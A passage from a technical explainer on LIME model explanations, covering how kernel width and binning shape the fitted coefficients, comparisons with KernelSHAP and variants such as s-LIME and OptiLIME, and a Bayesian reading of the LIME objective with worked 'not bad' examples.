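The surrogate has to match the classifier almost exactly on "not" and "bad", which fixes the difference between their coefficients at 0.3. But the overall level of the coefficients depends on the full review and the empty text, which have a combined weight of less than 2, so a penalty of 1 changes it a lot. The penalty lowers the coefficient for "not" from about 0.34 to about 0.24, and the coefficient for "bad" from about 0.04 to about −0.06, which reverses its sign. The surrogate's output for the full review is then 0.34, compared with the classifier's 0.8.

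This is an extreme case. With three or more distinct words, the shortened copies determine all the coefficients, and the penalty again makes little difference at 5,000 samples.

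## What the fitted weights measure and how kernel width changes them

LIME draws its samples at random, so its coefficients contain some noise. As the number of samples grows, the noise shrinks and the coefficients approach fixed values, which are the quantities LIME estimates.

The limits exist because weighted least squares uses the samples only through averages, such as the average of weight times output over the samples that keep a given feature. As the number of samples grows, each average approaches its expected value, so the coefficients approach their limits. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the limit for tabular data when the black box is itself linear, so that the right answer is already known.

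### A linear black box with binned features

Suppose the black box is f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b. Garreau and von Luxburg assume that the sampled features are independent and normally distributed, that quartiles divide each feature into four bins, and that the fit has no penalty. They also measure the distance in the kernel between the actual records, whereas the software measures it between masks. The coefficient of feature j then approaches

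βⱼ = aⱼ × (m_in − m_out)

where m_in is the weighted average of the feature over samples inside the instance's bin, and m_out is the weighted average over samples outside it. (The paper writes the same factor as −θⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)), where αⱼ is the share of the total weight inside the bin and θⱼ depends on the bin edges and the kernel width.) With n samples, the distance from the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

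The mask records only whether a feature's value is inside the bin, so the surrogate can only compare the average output inside the bin with the average output outside it. For a linear black box, the difference between these outputs is the slope aⱼ times the difference between the feature's average values inside and outside the bin. The slope is the partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes with that feature alone, so each LIME coefficient is proportional to its feature's partial derivative. A feature that the black box ignores gets a coefficient of zero.

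However, the factor in brackets differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of which have no effect, using 10,000 samples and a kernel width of 1. The coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. LIME identified the right two features and the right signs, but the coefficient of x₁ was nearly three times as large in magnitude as that of x₂, although the black box uses both equally. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared but that of x₁ did not.

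A single feature is enough to show why. Suppose it has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a slope of 10, and the instance's value is 0.5. The quartile bin around 0.5 runs from 0 to 0.67. The formula gives:

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −1.9 |
| 0.695 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3 |

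At a large width, most of the weight outside the bin falls on values below 0, so values inside the bin are higher on average and the coefficient is positive. At a small width, only samples close to 0.5 matter. The nearest bin edge is the upper one, so most of the weight outside the bin falls on values just above 0.67, and the coefficient is negative. At some width in between, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the feature's coefficient is zero, whatever its slope.

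In general, if the feature has mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the midpoint of the instance's bin is c, the coefficient is zero when

ν² = τ² (xⱼ − c) / (c − μ)

A width ν that satisfies this exists only when the midpoint lies between the feature's mean and the instance's value. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that a user could choose such a width by accident, or deliberately to hide a feature.

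The same formula explains why the surrogate is usually wrong at the instance. The surrogate's output there is the sum of its intercept and coefficients, which equals the black box's output at the average point inside the instance's bins. In the one-feature example with a width of 1, that average is 0.33 and the instance is at 0.5, so the surrogate is too low by 10 × 0.17 = 1.7. With several features the errors could cancel, but only by coincidence. The black box here is linear, so the error comes entirely from binning.

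Garreau and von Luxburg also checked the theory on Boston housing data with 13 features. At a kernel width of 1, the predicted coefficients matched LIME's output for a linear model and roughly matched it for a nonlinear one.

### The software's own weights

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the analysis to the weights the software uses and to almost any black box, again without a penalty. When distance is measured between masks, each feature outside its bin multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor, exp(−1 / 2ν²). The features therefore stay independent after weighting, and each feature's coefficient converges to the weighted average output when the feature is in the instance's bin, minus the weighted average output when it is in any other bin.

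For a linear black box, the kernel width now cancels out, because all the other bins get the same weight. The coefficient is the slope times the difference between the average value in the instance's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. The choice of bins can therefore make a feature's coefficient zero even when its slope is not. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* demonstrates this with features spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an instance near the middle. With four bins, a value just above 0 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, and the difference is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.3. With five bins, it falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose average is 0. The mean of the other bins' averages is also 0, so the difference is zero. In the paper's experiment, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

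The default of four bins doesn't rule this out. If a skewed feature such as income has bin averages of 1, 2, 4 and 9, the third bin's average equals the average of the other three. LIME would then give anyone in the third bin a coefficient of zero for income when the black box is linear, however steep its slope.

The kernel width matters when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The width then determines how much weight goes to samples in which the other features keep their original values. Changing it can reverse a coefficient's sign. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* plots four coefficients for a nonlinear model of wine data, and one of them is negative at some widths and positive at others.

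### What the default width is

Published accounts disagree about the default width for tables. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give it as 0.75. The source code, *lime tabular*, computes the square root of the number of columns and multiplies it by 0.75, and the documentation of lime gives the same rule. The table compares the versions for a dataset with d = 10 columns, using the software's kernel and four bins per column:

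| Source | Stated default | Width for ten columns | Average sample weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lime tabular* | 0.75 × √d | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* | √(0.75 × d) | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| Garreau and von Luxburg | 0.75 × d | 7.5 | 0.94 |
| Gaudel and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

Someone who sets the width to 0.75, believing it to be the default, will get a very different explanation from the one the true default gives. The smaller width also strengthens the effect of the ridge penalty. At the true default, 5,000 samples have a total weight of about 2,600, and a penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficients by about 0.2%. At a width of 0.75, the total weight is about 15, and the same penalty shrinks them by about a fifth. The theory without a penalty is therefore a good approximation for tabular data at the default settings, but not at much smaller widths.

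The default width is also less local than LIME's name suggests. A sample with every feature in a different bin from the instance still gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. With ten columns, a given feature is in the instance's bin in 25% of the samples, and weighting raises that share only to 27%. A default explanation of a table row therefore measures roughly an average effect over the whole range of the data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* describes the default as satisfactory because large widths avoid the range in which coefficients vanish or change sign. That is a reasonable argument for stability, but such a large width gives up most of the locality the kernel was meant to provide.

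For images, the default kernel width is 0.25 with cosine distance. For text, the code sets the width to 25 but multiplies cosine distances by 100, so Mardaoui and Garreau treat it as 0.25 as well.

### Text and images

The limit is more complicated for text. The sampler first picks how many words to delete, which makes the presence of one word correlated with the presence of another. The formula for one word's coefficient therefore also involves averages for all the other words.

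Mardaoui and Garreau worked out LIME's coefficients for models that use TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in a document but rare in the collection. If the black box is linear in these scores, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the black box's own coefficient times the word's score in the document. This is approximate because TF-IDF vectors are scaled to a fixed length, so deleting one word raises the scores of the rest. For simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the prediction.

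Both results are reassuring, but the width can still change an explanation. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

Their guarantee that LIME gets close to its limit is also weak at the default width, because the number of samples it requires contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ when ν is 0.25. This is a worst-case bound, and their experiments agree with the formulas at ordinary sample sizes, but the theorem alone is not enough reason to trust 5,000 samples.

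For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficient for a patch is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method adds up the black box's gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. If the black box is linear, hiding a patch changes the output by the sum, over its pixels, of the slope times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. That sum is LIME's coefficient, and it also equals the sum of the integrated gradients if the reference image uses the same replacements.

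For both tables and text, the limiting explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their limiting explanations. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its limiting explanation is the average of the trees'. However, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models built from trees, which divide the inputs into boxes whose edges may not match LIME's bins.

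### Equal weights, extreme locality and Shapley values

In the "not bad" example, the classifier's output is 0.5 − 0.1 × not − 0.4 × bad + 0.8 × not × bad. Let P be the share of the total weight on texts that contain a given word. With each mask occurring once and a weight that falls by the same factor for each deleted word, P is the same for both words and the coefficients are

- "not": −0.1 + 0.8P
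- "bad": −0.4 + 0.8P

Equal weights give P = ½. As the kernel gets narrower, P approaches 1. Changing the width therefore moves the coefficients as follows:

| Weighting | P | Intercept | "not" | "bad" | Surrogate for "not bad" | Surrogate for empty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Halved per deleted word | 2/3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
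| Extremely local | 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

The classifier gives 0.8 for the full review and 0.5 for the empty text. The extremely local surrogate matches the classifier exactly on the review and both one-word texts. Its coefficients are the effects of deleting one word from the review. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.7, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4. However, the surrogate predicts −0.30 for the empty text, which is not a possible probability.

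With equal weights, "bad" gets zero because its opposite effects with and without "not" cancel out. Both sets of coefficients are correct, but the local ones suit a user who wants to know how slight edits to this review would change the prediction, while the equal-weight ones suit a user who wants each word's average effect.

The sign of a coefficient can depend on the kernel width. If the classifier gave "not bad" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the coefficient of "bad" would be −0.4 + 0.6P. This is −0.1 with equal weights, zero when each deleted word halves the weight, and 0.2 in the extremely local case.

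The equal-weight coefficients, 0.3 and 0, are also the Shapley values of the two words. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Adding "not" first changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it after "bad" changes the output from 0.1 to 0.8. The average of −0.1 and 0.7 is 0.3. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and 0.4, which average to zero. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between the outputs for the full review and the empty text.

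This agreement is specific to two features. Suppose a three-word text scores 1 when complete and 0 if any word is missing. By symmetry, each word's Shapley value is 1/3. With equal weights, LIME gives each word 1/4, because a word changes the score only when both others are present, which is one of four equally weighted combinations. The Shapley value instead gives the same total weight to each possible number of other words present (zero, one or two), so the single combination with both present gets 1/3 of the weight.

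KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from the same kind of weighted regression as LIME by replacing the proximity kernel. If k of d features are present, the weight of a mask is

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly on both.

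For "not bad", this fixes the intercept at 0.5 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.3. To match the remaining two texts exactly, "not" would need a coefficient of −0.1 and "bad" one of −0.4, but these sum to −0.5, which is 0.8 too low. Because the two texts have equal weights, least squares adds 0.4 to each coefficient, which gives 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". These are the same coefficients as when all four texts have equal weights, but the surrogate now gives the correct 0.8 for the full review and 0.5 for the empty text.

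The KernelSHAP kernel gives the most weight to texts that keep nearly all or almost none of the instance's words, so it doesn't measure closeness to the instance. For a ten-word instance, a text missing one word and a text with only one word left both get a weight of 0.1, while one with five words left gets about 0.0014. LIME's kernel would give the text with one word left much less weight than the text missing one. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence between KernelSHAP, exact Shapley values and certain weighted regressions among the results that one can see only by comparing the methods' mathematical assumptions.

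On tabular data, KernelSHAP also differs from LIME in that it does not bin the features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes that for a linear black box, KernelSHAP gives each feature the slope times the difference between the instance's value and the feature's mean. For the earlier feature with slope 10, mean 0 and value 0.5, KernelSHAP gives 5, while LIME's coefficient ranged from −1.9 to 4.3 depending on the kernel width.

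### Why very small widths give empty explanations

A very narrow kernel can produce an empty explanation. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction on the UCI wine data with binning turned off, and at a kernel width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. At widths of 0.75 and 100 the coefficients were not zero, but the ranking of the features differed between the two widths.

Gaudel and colleagues attribute the zeros to LIME drawing its samples before it applies the kernel, without regard to the kernel's width. At a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the instance itself, and one point can't determine a slope. Binned tables have the same problem. A very local explanation should depend on samples that change exactly one feature, but with ten columns and four bins, only about one sample in 35,000 does so, and a run of 5,000 will usually contain none.

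The ridge penalty then pulls the coefficients to zero, as *GLIME* describes. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue in *OptiLIME* for removing the penalty, on the grounds that ridge regression is useful when the data are noisy and the black box's outputs contain no noise. Removing the penalty would prevent this shrinkage, but the fit would then depend heavily on the few samples that happened to land closest to the instance.

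*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states that the coefficients approach zero as the kernel width approaches zero, even in its theory, which has no penalty. This can't be true in general, because it also proves that the coefficients for a linear black box don't depend on the width. The zeros in its experiments probably come from the ridge penalty, which was left at its default value.

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws samples at distances comparable to the kernel width and weights them all equally. For tables, it adds normally distributed noise to the instance, with the width as the standard deviation. For images, it blends each patch with black by a random amount up to the width, instead of hiding patches completely. If the black box is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient as the width shrinks, instead of collapsing to zero.

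(*S-LIME* is an ambiguous name. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, uses it for a different method that estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.)

To test s-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues used black boxes simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and measured recall, the share of those features that appeared in the explanation. Both methods used the width that gave them the best average R²:

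| Dataset | Black box | Recall, s-LIME | Recall, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Compas | Decision tree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.95 | 0.94 |

s-LIME has a clear advantage over LIME for logistic regression, which is smooth, but none for decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and at a small width s-LIME returns zeros, which are correct but useless. Random forests have the same problem, and Gaudel and colleagues recommend a larger width or a rule-based explanation. For neural networks on images and time series, s-LIME mostly had a higher R² than LIME. The exception was VGG16 on handwritten digits, where s-LIME scored 0.56 and LIME 0.57.

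s-LIME needs inputs that can change gradually, so it doesn't work for text, where a word like "bad" is either in a review or not.

### Choosing a width

Gaudel and colleagues suggest choosing the width with the highest R². In their experiments on time series with known important regions, explanations covered those regions best at about the width where R² peaked. This is useful because R² can be computed without knowing the black box's internals. But the best width can differ greatly between instances. For three stellar light curves classified by a deep neural network, the best s-LIME widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression, one width suited all the instances.

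OptiLIME, a method from Visani and colleagues, instead looks for the largest kernel width that keeps R² at or above a minimum the user chooses. They expect R² to fall as the width grows, since a straight line approximates a smooth curve less well over a longer stretch. They also expect repeated runs to agree more with a wider kernel, because the samples with substantial weight are more spread out. Both patterns held in their test on a curve with one input. OptiLIME therefore lets R² fall to the user's minimum to make the explanations as stable as possible.

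OptiLIME searches for the width with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next width to try. In the one-input test, it tried 20 random widths and then 40 chosen this way. At LIME's default of 5,000 samples per run, 60 trials would require 300,000 black-box queries for a single explanation.

Visani and colleagues also applied OptiLIME, with a target R² of 0.9, to a model that predicts risk of death and was trained on medical records of 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. That difference is plausible, but two people are too few to test the method.

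OptiLIME's assumption that R² falls steadily with width doesn't always hold. On the wine data, Gaudel and colleagues found that R² did not consistently rise or fall with width. For the two instances they plotted, it never exceeded 0.6, so a user who asked for 0.9 would not get it at any width. BayLIME, a version of LIME with an explicit prior, aims instead to make the explanation less sensitive to the width.

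Choosing the kernel width by R² can also favour describing small edits over measuring average effects. For "not bad", R² is 0.36 with equal weights, 0.59 when each deleted word halves the weight, and 0.90 when each deleted word divides it by ten. A target of 0.9 would therefore give coefficients of about 0.63 for "not" and 0.33 for "bad". These describe small edits to the review well, but measuring the words' average effects requires the equal-weight fit, despite its much lower R².

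## Deriving the LIME objective as a Bayesian posterior

LIME picks the surrogate with the smallest sum of loss and complexity penalty. Under two assumptions, that surrogate also has the highest posterior probability, making it the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. The assumptions are about how far the black box's outputs stray from the surrogate and which surrogates are plausible before any query.

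### From the loss to a likelihood

For the likelihood, the data are the black box's outputs on the perturbed samples. A surrogate alone gives a single number for each sample, so the derivation adds an error term:

f(zᵢ) = g(zᵢ′) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance s² / πᵢ

Here πᵢ is short for the proximity weight πₓ(zᵢ), and s² is the residual variance, the error variance for a sample with weight 1. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) uses this error model. Since the outputs usually contain no noise, εᵢ stands for the mismatch between the simple surrogate and the more complicated model.

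Dividing the variance by the weight allows larger errors on samples far from the instance. In the "not bad" example, the weight halves with each deleted word. If s is 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.10 for the full review, 0.14 for "not" or "bad" alone, and 0.20 for the empty text. The surrogate that uses both words is off by between 0.9 and 1.8 standard deviations on these texts, so none of its errors would be surprising under the assumed distribution.

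The normal distribution gives each output the density

p(f(zᵢ) | g) = cᵢ × exp(−πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ′))² / 2s²)

The factor cᵢ depends on s² and πᵢ but not on the surrogate. If the errors are independent, the likelihood of all the outputs is the product of these densities. Taking the natural logarithm and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum:

−log p(data | g) = Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ′))² / 2s² + constant = L / 2s² + constant

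The surrogate with the smallest locality-weighted loss therefore has the highest likelihood. The same holds for KernelSHAP, whose infinite weights on the full and empty inputs correspond to zero error variance.

### From the penalty to a prior

The derivation uses the prior

p(g) ∝ exp(−Ω(g) / 2s²)

where ∝ means "proportional to". A surrogate with no penalty gets the most prior weight, and the weight falls exponentially as the penalty rises. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant, and its negative logarithm is

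−log p(g | data) = [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)] / 2s² + constant

Since 2s² is the same positive number for every surrogate, dividing by it doesn't change how they rank, so the surrogate that minimises L + Ω also maximises the posterior.

The choice of surrogate doesn't depend on s², as long as s² is fixed in advance and Ω stays the same. If the user estimated s² together with the surrogate, the objective would contain the logarithm of the loss and would no longer be LIME's. The result also applies only to the exact minimum. K-Lasso and forward selection search for this minimum but may return a surrogate with a lower posterior.

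Slack and colleagues come closest to stating this equivalence for LIME itself. They combine the error model above with a normal prior on the coefficients, and remark that the posterior mean then equals LIME's feature weights. A normal posterior peaks at its mean, so this is also the MAP estimate. Their printed objective for LIME has no penalty, but they give the ridge regression solution with λ = 1. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) independently derived a similar formula in *BayLIME*. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) and *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) restate the weighted Bayesian regression.

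These works cover linear surrogates with normal priors. For any other Ω, the equivalence follows from a standard result that Rougier and Priebe (2019) set out for statistical models in general in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*. A penalty R added to a negative log likelihood acts as a prior proportional to exp(−R), and the penalised fit is the MAP estimate. Rougier and Priebe assume the prior is proper, meaning its total probability is one.

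### The prior behind each penalty

Each common choice of Ω corresponds to a different prior:

| Penalty Ω(g) | Implied prior |
|---|---|
| Cost c for each non-zero coefficient | Each extra feature multiplies the prior by exp(−c / 2s²) |
| Hard limit of K features | Equal weight for every surrogate with up to K features, none beyond |
| Lasso: λ × sum of absolute coefficients | Independent Laplace distributions with scale 2s² / λ |
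| Ridge: λ × sum of squared coefficients | Independent normal distributions with variance s² / λ |

Published descriptions of LIME differ on which row applies. Ribeiro and colleagues use the hard limit. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes Ω as a lasso penalty. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) notes that a penalty on the size of the coefficients gives ridge regression. The software usually combines the hard limit with the ridge penalty.

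With a penalty of c per feature, the prior includes each feature independently with the same probability. If c / 2s² is 1, including a feature multiplies the prior by 0.37, so each feature has a 27% prior chance of being in the surrogate.

The hard limit favours simplicity much less than it seems to. For a text of 100 distinct words and K = 10, about 19 trillion sets of words fall within the limit, all with the same prior weight, and about 89% of them contain exactly ten words. A user who adopted this prior would be almost certain, before seeing any data, that the explanation needs nine or ten words.

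The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, which is why the lasso can set coefficients to exactly zero. But the distribution is continuous, so the probability that a coefficient equals zero is zero, both before and after the queries. The short list of features comes from reporting only the posterior's highest point. Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, makes the general point that sparsity-inducing priors don't lead to truly sparse posteriors.

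For ridge regression, the software's default of λ = 1 gives each coefficient a prior standard deviation of s, the same prior that Slack and colleagues use. With s = 0.1, the unpenalised coefficient of "not", 0.433, is rather implausible under this prior because it is more than four standard deviations from zero. But thousands of samples usually outweigh the prior.

The first two rows don't restrict the size of the coefficients. A flat prior over all possible values is improper because it integrates to infinity. This doesn't change where the minimum is, but it matters when comparing sets of features by their marginal likelihoods. Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, also argue that a reader's wish for a short list is a preference and belongs in a utility function rather than in a prior.

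### Scoring the four explanations of "not bad"

The two words of "not bad" allow four sets of features: neither word, "bad", "not", or both. Let 2s² be 0.02, so that s is 0.1, and let Ω be 0.02 per feature. After division by 2s², each feature costs 1, and the score of a set is its weighted error divided by 0.02, plus the number of features:

| Features | Prior | Error / 0.02 | Cost | Score | Share of exp(−score) |
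|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 53% | 8.69 | 0 | 8.69 | 1.5% |
| "bad" | 20% | 8.25 | 1 | 9.25 | 0.9% |
| "not" | 20% | 4.00 | 1 | 5.00 | 62% |
| both | 7% | 3.56 | 2 | 5.56 | 36% |

The last column shows exp(−score) for each set, computed with its best-fitting coefficients and divided by the total for all four sets. The queries move most of the weight from the empty explanation to the two that contain "not".

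LIME would return "not" with a coefficient of 0.433. Its output would not show that the explanation with both words scores more than half as high, or that the other two are nearly ruled out. The output would look the same if the best explanation had scored a thousand times higher than the next best.

Changing s² changes the shares but not which explanation wins. With Ω still at 0.02 per feature, doubling s² lowers the share of "not" to 49%, and dividing s² by ten raises it to 99.6%. LIME's objective is the same for both of these values as for the original. Calculating the winner's share therefore requires supplying or estimating s², which LIME itself does not require.

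Lee (2023), in *Loss-based Objective and Penalizing Priors for Model Selection Problems*, explains that picking the set with the highest share is the best choice if all wrong sets are equally bad. If the aim is instead to minimize the expected number of features wrongly included or left out, the best set contains every feature whose total probability is above one half. If we treat the shares as probabilities, "not" has 98% and "bad" has 36%, so the best set is again "not" alone. But if leaving out a relevant word is more than about 1.7 times as bad as including an irrelevant one, the best choice is to show both.

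A user could also average over the models instead of choosing one. Mattei's (2019) survey, *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, recommends this when no model clearly stands out. Here the averaged coefficients would be about 0.42 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", where a word's coefficient counts as zero in any set that leaves the word out. The small value for "bad" reflects doubt about whether the word belongs in the explanation. However, averaging normally gives every feature a non-zero coefficient, so the explanation of a long text would no longer be short.

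### Marginal likelihoods and the Occam factor

The shares above are plug-in scores, since each set gets credit for its single best choice of coefficients. Bayesian model selection in the usual sense compares marginal likelihoods instead. For a set of features M with coefficients w, the marginal likelihood is

p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | w, M) p(w | M) dw

This is the average likelihood over all the values that the coefficients could take, weighted by their prior. Mattei puts the contrast simply: the Bayesian approach integrates the likelihood, while penalty-based approaches maximise it and add a penalty. LIME belongs to the second group. MAP estimation and model selection are easy to confuse here because both use Bayes' rule and both end with one winner. (Zhao and colleagues use "Bayesian model selection" for something narrower, namely estimating the precision of the prior and of the errors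 by maximising the marginal likelihood.)

The average requires a proper prior on the coefficients. Suppose that each coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero, that all four sets of features are equally probable beforehand, and that s is still 0.1. The intercept can keep a flat prior because it appears in all four models, an exception that Mattei allows. The posterior probabilities then depend on the standard deviation of the coefficients' prior:

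| Prior standard deviation | Neither | "bad" | "not" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 68% | 28% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% | 72% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 76% | 0.3% | 24% | 0.1% |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is reasonable because the coefficients describe changes in a probability. The resulting figures are close to the plug-in shares, but that is partly luck. With a standard deviation of 50, which a user might choose to be neutral, the empty explanation has the highest posterior probability even though "not" fits the data far better. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which very diffuse priors on the coefficients lead to the simplest model, whatever the data. The best-fitting coefficients and the plug-in shares don't depend on this prior.

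A wide prior spreads its probability over coefficients that fit badly, which lowers the average likelihood. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the queries narrow the coefficient of "not" to a posterior standard deviation of 0.136, or 27% of the prior width. With a prior standard deviation of 50, the posterior width is only 0.3% of the prior width. This ratio is the main part of the Occam factor, which is multiplied by the best-fit likelihood to give the approximate marginal likelihood. The factor is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses when the evidence doesn't favour complicated ones.

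Rougier and Priebe give an exact version. The log marginal likelihood equals the log likelihood at the MAP estimate minus a term they name flexibility:

flexibility = log (posterior density at the MAP estimate / prior density at the MAP estimate)

A model is flexible if the data can concentrate its probability in a small region. For the surrogate with "not" alone and a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the density at the fitted coefficient rises from 0.58 before the queries to 2.93 after them. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.62. Each word's effect on the log marginal likelihood is then:

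| Word added | Gain in log likelihood | Flexibility | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 4.67 | 1.62 | 3.05 |
| "bad" | 0.44 | 1.33 | −0.89 |

Adding "not" improves the fit by clearly more than the penalty for an extra feature, but adding "bad" doesn't. This penalty follows from the prior on the coefficients rather than being set by hand. It is slightly higher than the penalty of 1 in the plug-in calculation, so the explanation with both words gets 28% instead of 36%. LIME's hard limit on the number of features adds no penalty for "bad" when K = 2.

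Mattei distinguishes two forms of Occam's razor in Bayesian statistics. The first gives simpler models a higher prior probability, as Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed a century ago. The second comes from the marginal likelihood, which favours the simpler of two models that explain the data equally well. Interpreted as a prior, LIME's Ω corresponds only to the first form. LIME never averages over the coefficients to compute a marginal likelihood, so any preference for short explanations has to come from the user's choice of Ω.

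### BIC

Marginal likelihoods are often hard to calculate, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a popular approximation. It subtracts ½ log N from the maximised log likelihood for each coefficient, where N is the number of data points. This penalty arises because the posterior narrows as N grows. A coefficient's posterior standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√N, so its peak posterior density rises in proportion to √N, whose logarithm is ½ log N.

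To use BIC in LIME, a user would set Ω to s² log N per feature. At the default of 5,000 samples, the penalty per feature would be 4.26 on the scale where it was previously 1. The loss would still grow much faster than the penalty as N increases, because it is a sum over all the samples. If each of the four masks of "not bad" occurred 1,250 times, leaving out "bad" would raise the loss by 11.1 and lower the penalty by only 0.085. BIC would therefore include both words, as it would almost any word with a real effect.

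With only the four original samples, BIC's penalty is 0.69 per feature. The exact flexibility penalty was 1.62 for "not" and 1.33 for "bad", so BIC's is too small by a factor of about two. BIC gives a probability of 55% to the model with only "not" and 43% to the model with both words, compared with 68% and 28% from the marginal likelihoods.

Rougier and Priebe prove that BIC's penalty and flexibility grow at the same rate for a linear model with normal errors and a fixed number of coefficients. But the difference between the two doesn't shrink to zero, because it depends on the width of the prior, which BIC leaves out. Rougier and Priebe advise against replacing flexibility with BIC's penalty even for linear models, and consider it a poor approximation in general because many modern models don't have a roughly normal posterior. LIME's linear surrogates with normal errors avoid the problem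 of a non-normal posterior, but BIC still leaves out the width of their prior.

### Description length

The same scores also measure the length of a message. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, so likely things get short codes. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the black box's outputs to someone who already has the list of masks. The sender can first describe a surrogate, then the gaps between its outputs and the black box's. The prior determines the length of the first part, and the likelihood determines the length of the second. Minimising L + Ω minimises the total length. Choosing models this way is called the minimum description length principle.

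For "not bad", a cost of 1 per feature is 1.44 bits. The message that uses "not" alone is the shortest. The one with both words is 0.8 bits longer, and the one with neither is 5.3 bits longer. (The sender has to round the outputs, since an exact decimal could need infinitely many bits, but fine rounding adds the same length to every message.)

The BIC penalty corresponds to the number of bits needed to send the coefficients. With N samples, the data determine a coefficient only to within roughly 1/√N, so further digits are not worth sending. Writing a coefficient to that precision takes about ½ log₂ N bits, or 6.1 bits for 5,000 samples.

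The description-length reading may suit LIME better than talk of probable surrogates, because a code can be short without being true, and nobody believes that the classifier works by summing two word weights. This reading also makes the hard limit's weakness easy to see. The hard limit weights every allowed set of features equally, so with 100 words and K = 10, naming a set takes 44 bits whether it contains one word or ten. Lee mentions priors that first give equal probability to each number of features, then divide it equally among the sets of that size. Under such a prior, naming a single word takes about 10 bits and naming ten words takes about 47, which gives a one-word explanation an advantage over a ten-word one.

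## How far the Bayesian reading holds

The MAP reading of LIME is algebraically correct, but whether the resulting posterior describes what someone could reasonably believe depends on the error model, the prior and the search.

### Misfit treated as noise

The derivation adds a random error to the surrogate's output, but most trained models contain no randomness. Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, count this as an advantage of explaining a model over explaining nature, because the same input always gives the same output. The example classifier returns 0.1 for "bad" every time LIME queries it. The gap of −0.178 between the classifier and the two-word surrogate is therefore misfit rather than random error. Recent work still uses the noise model. For example, *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* puts a prior on the error variance, as one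 would for noisy measurements.

For "not bad", LIME can query all four masks, which fixes the best-fitting coefficient of "not" at exactly 0.433. Yet the posterior for that coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.136 (the prior's was 0.5). Since no uncertainty about the best-fitting coefficient remains, this width mostly reflects the misfit that the analyst assumed when setting s to 0.1.

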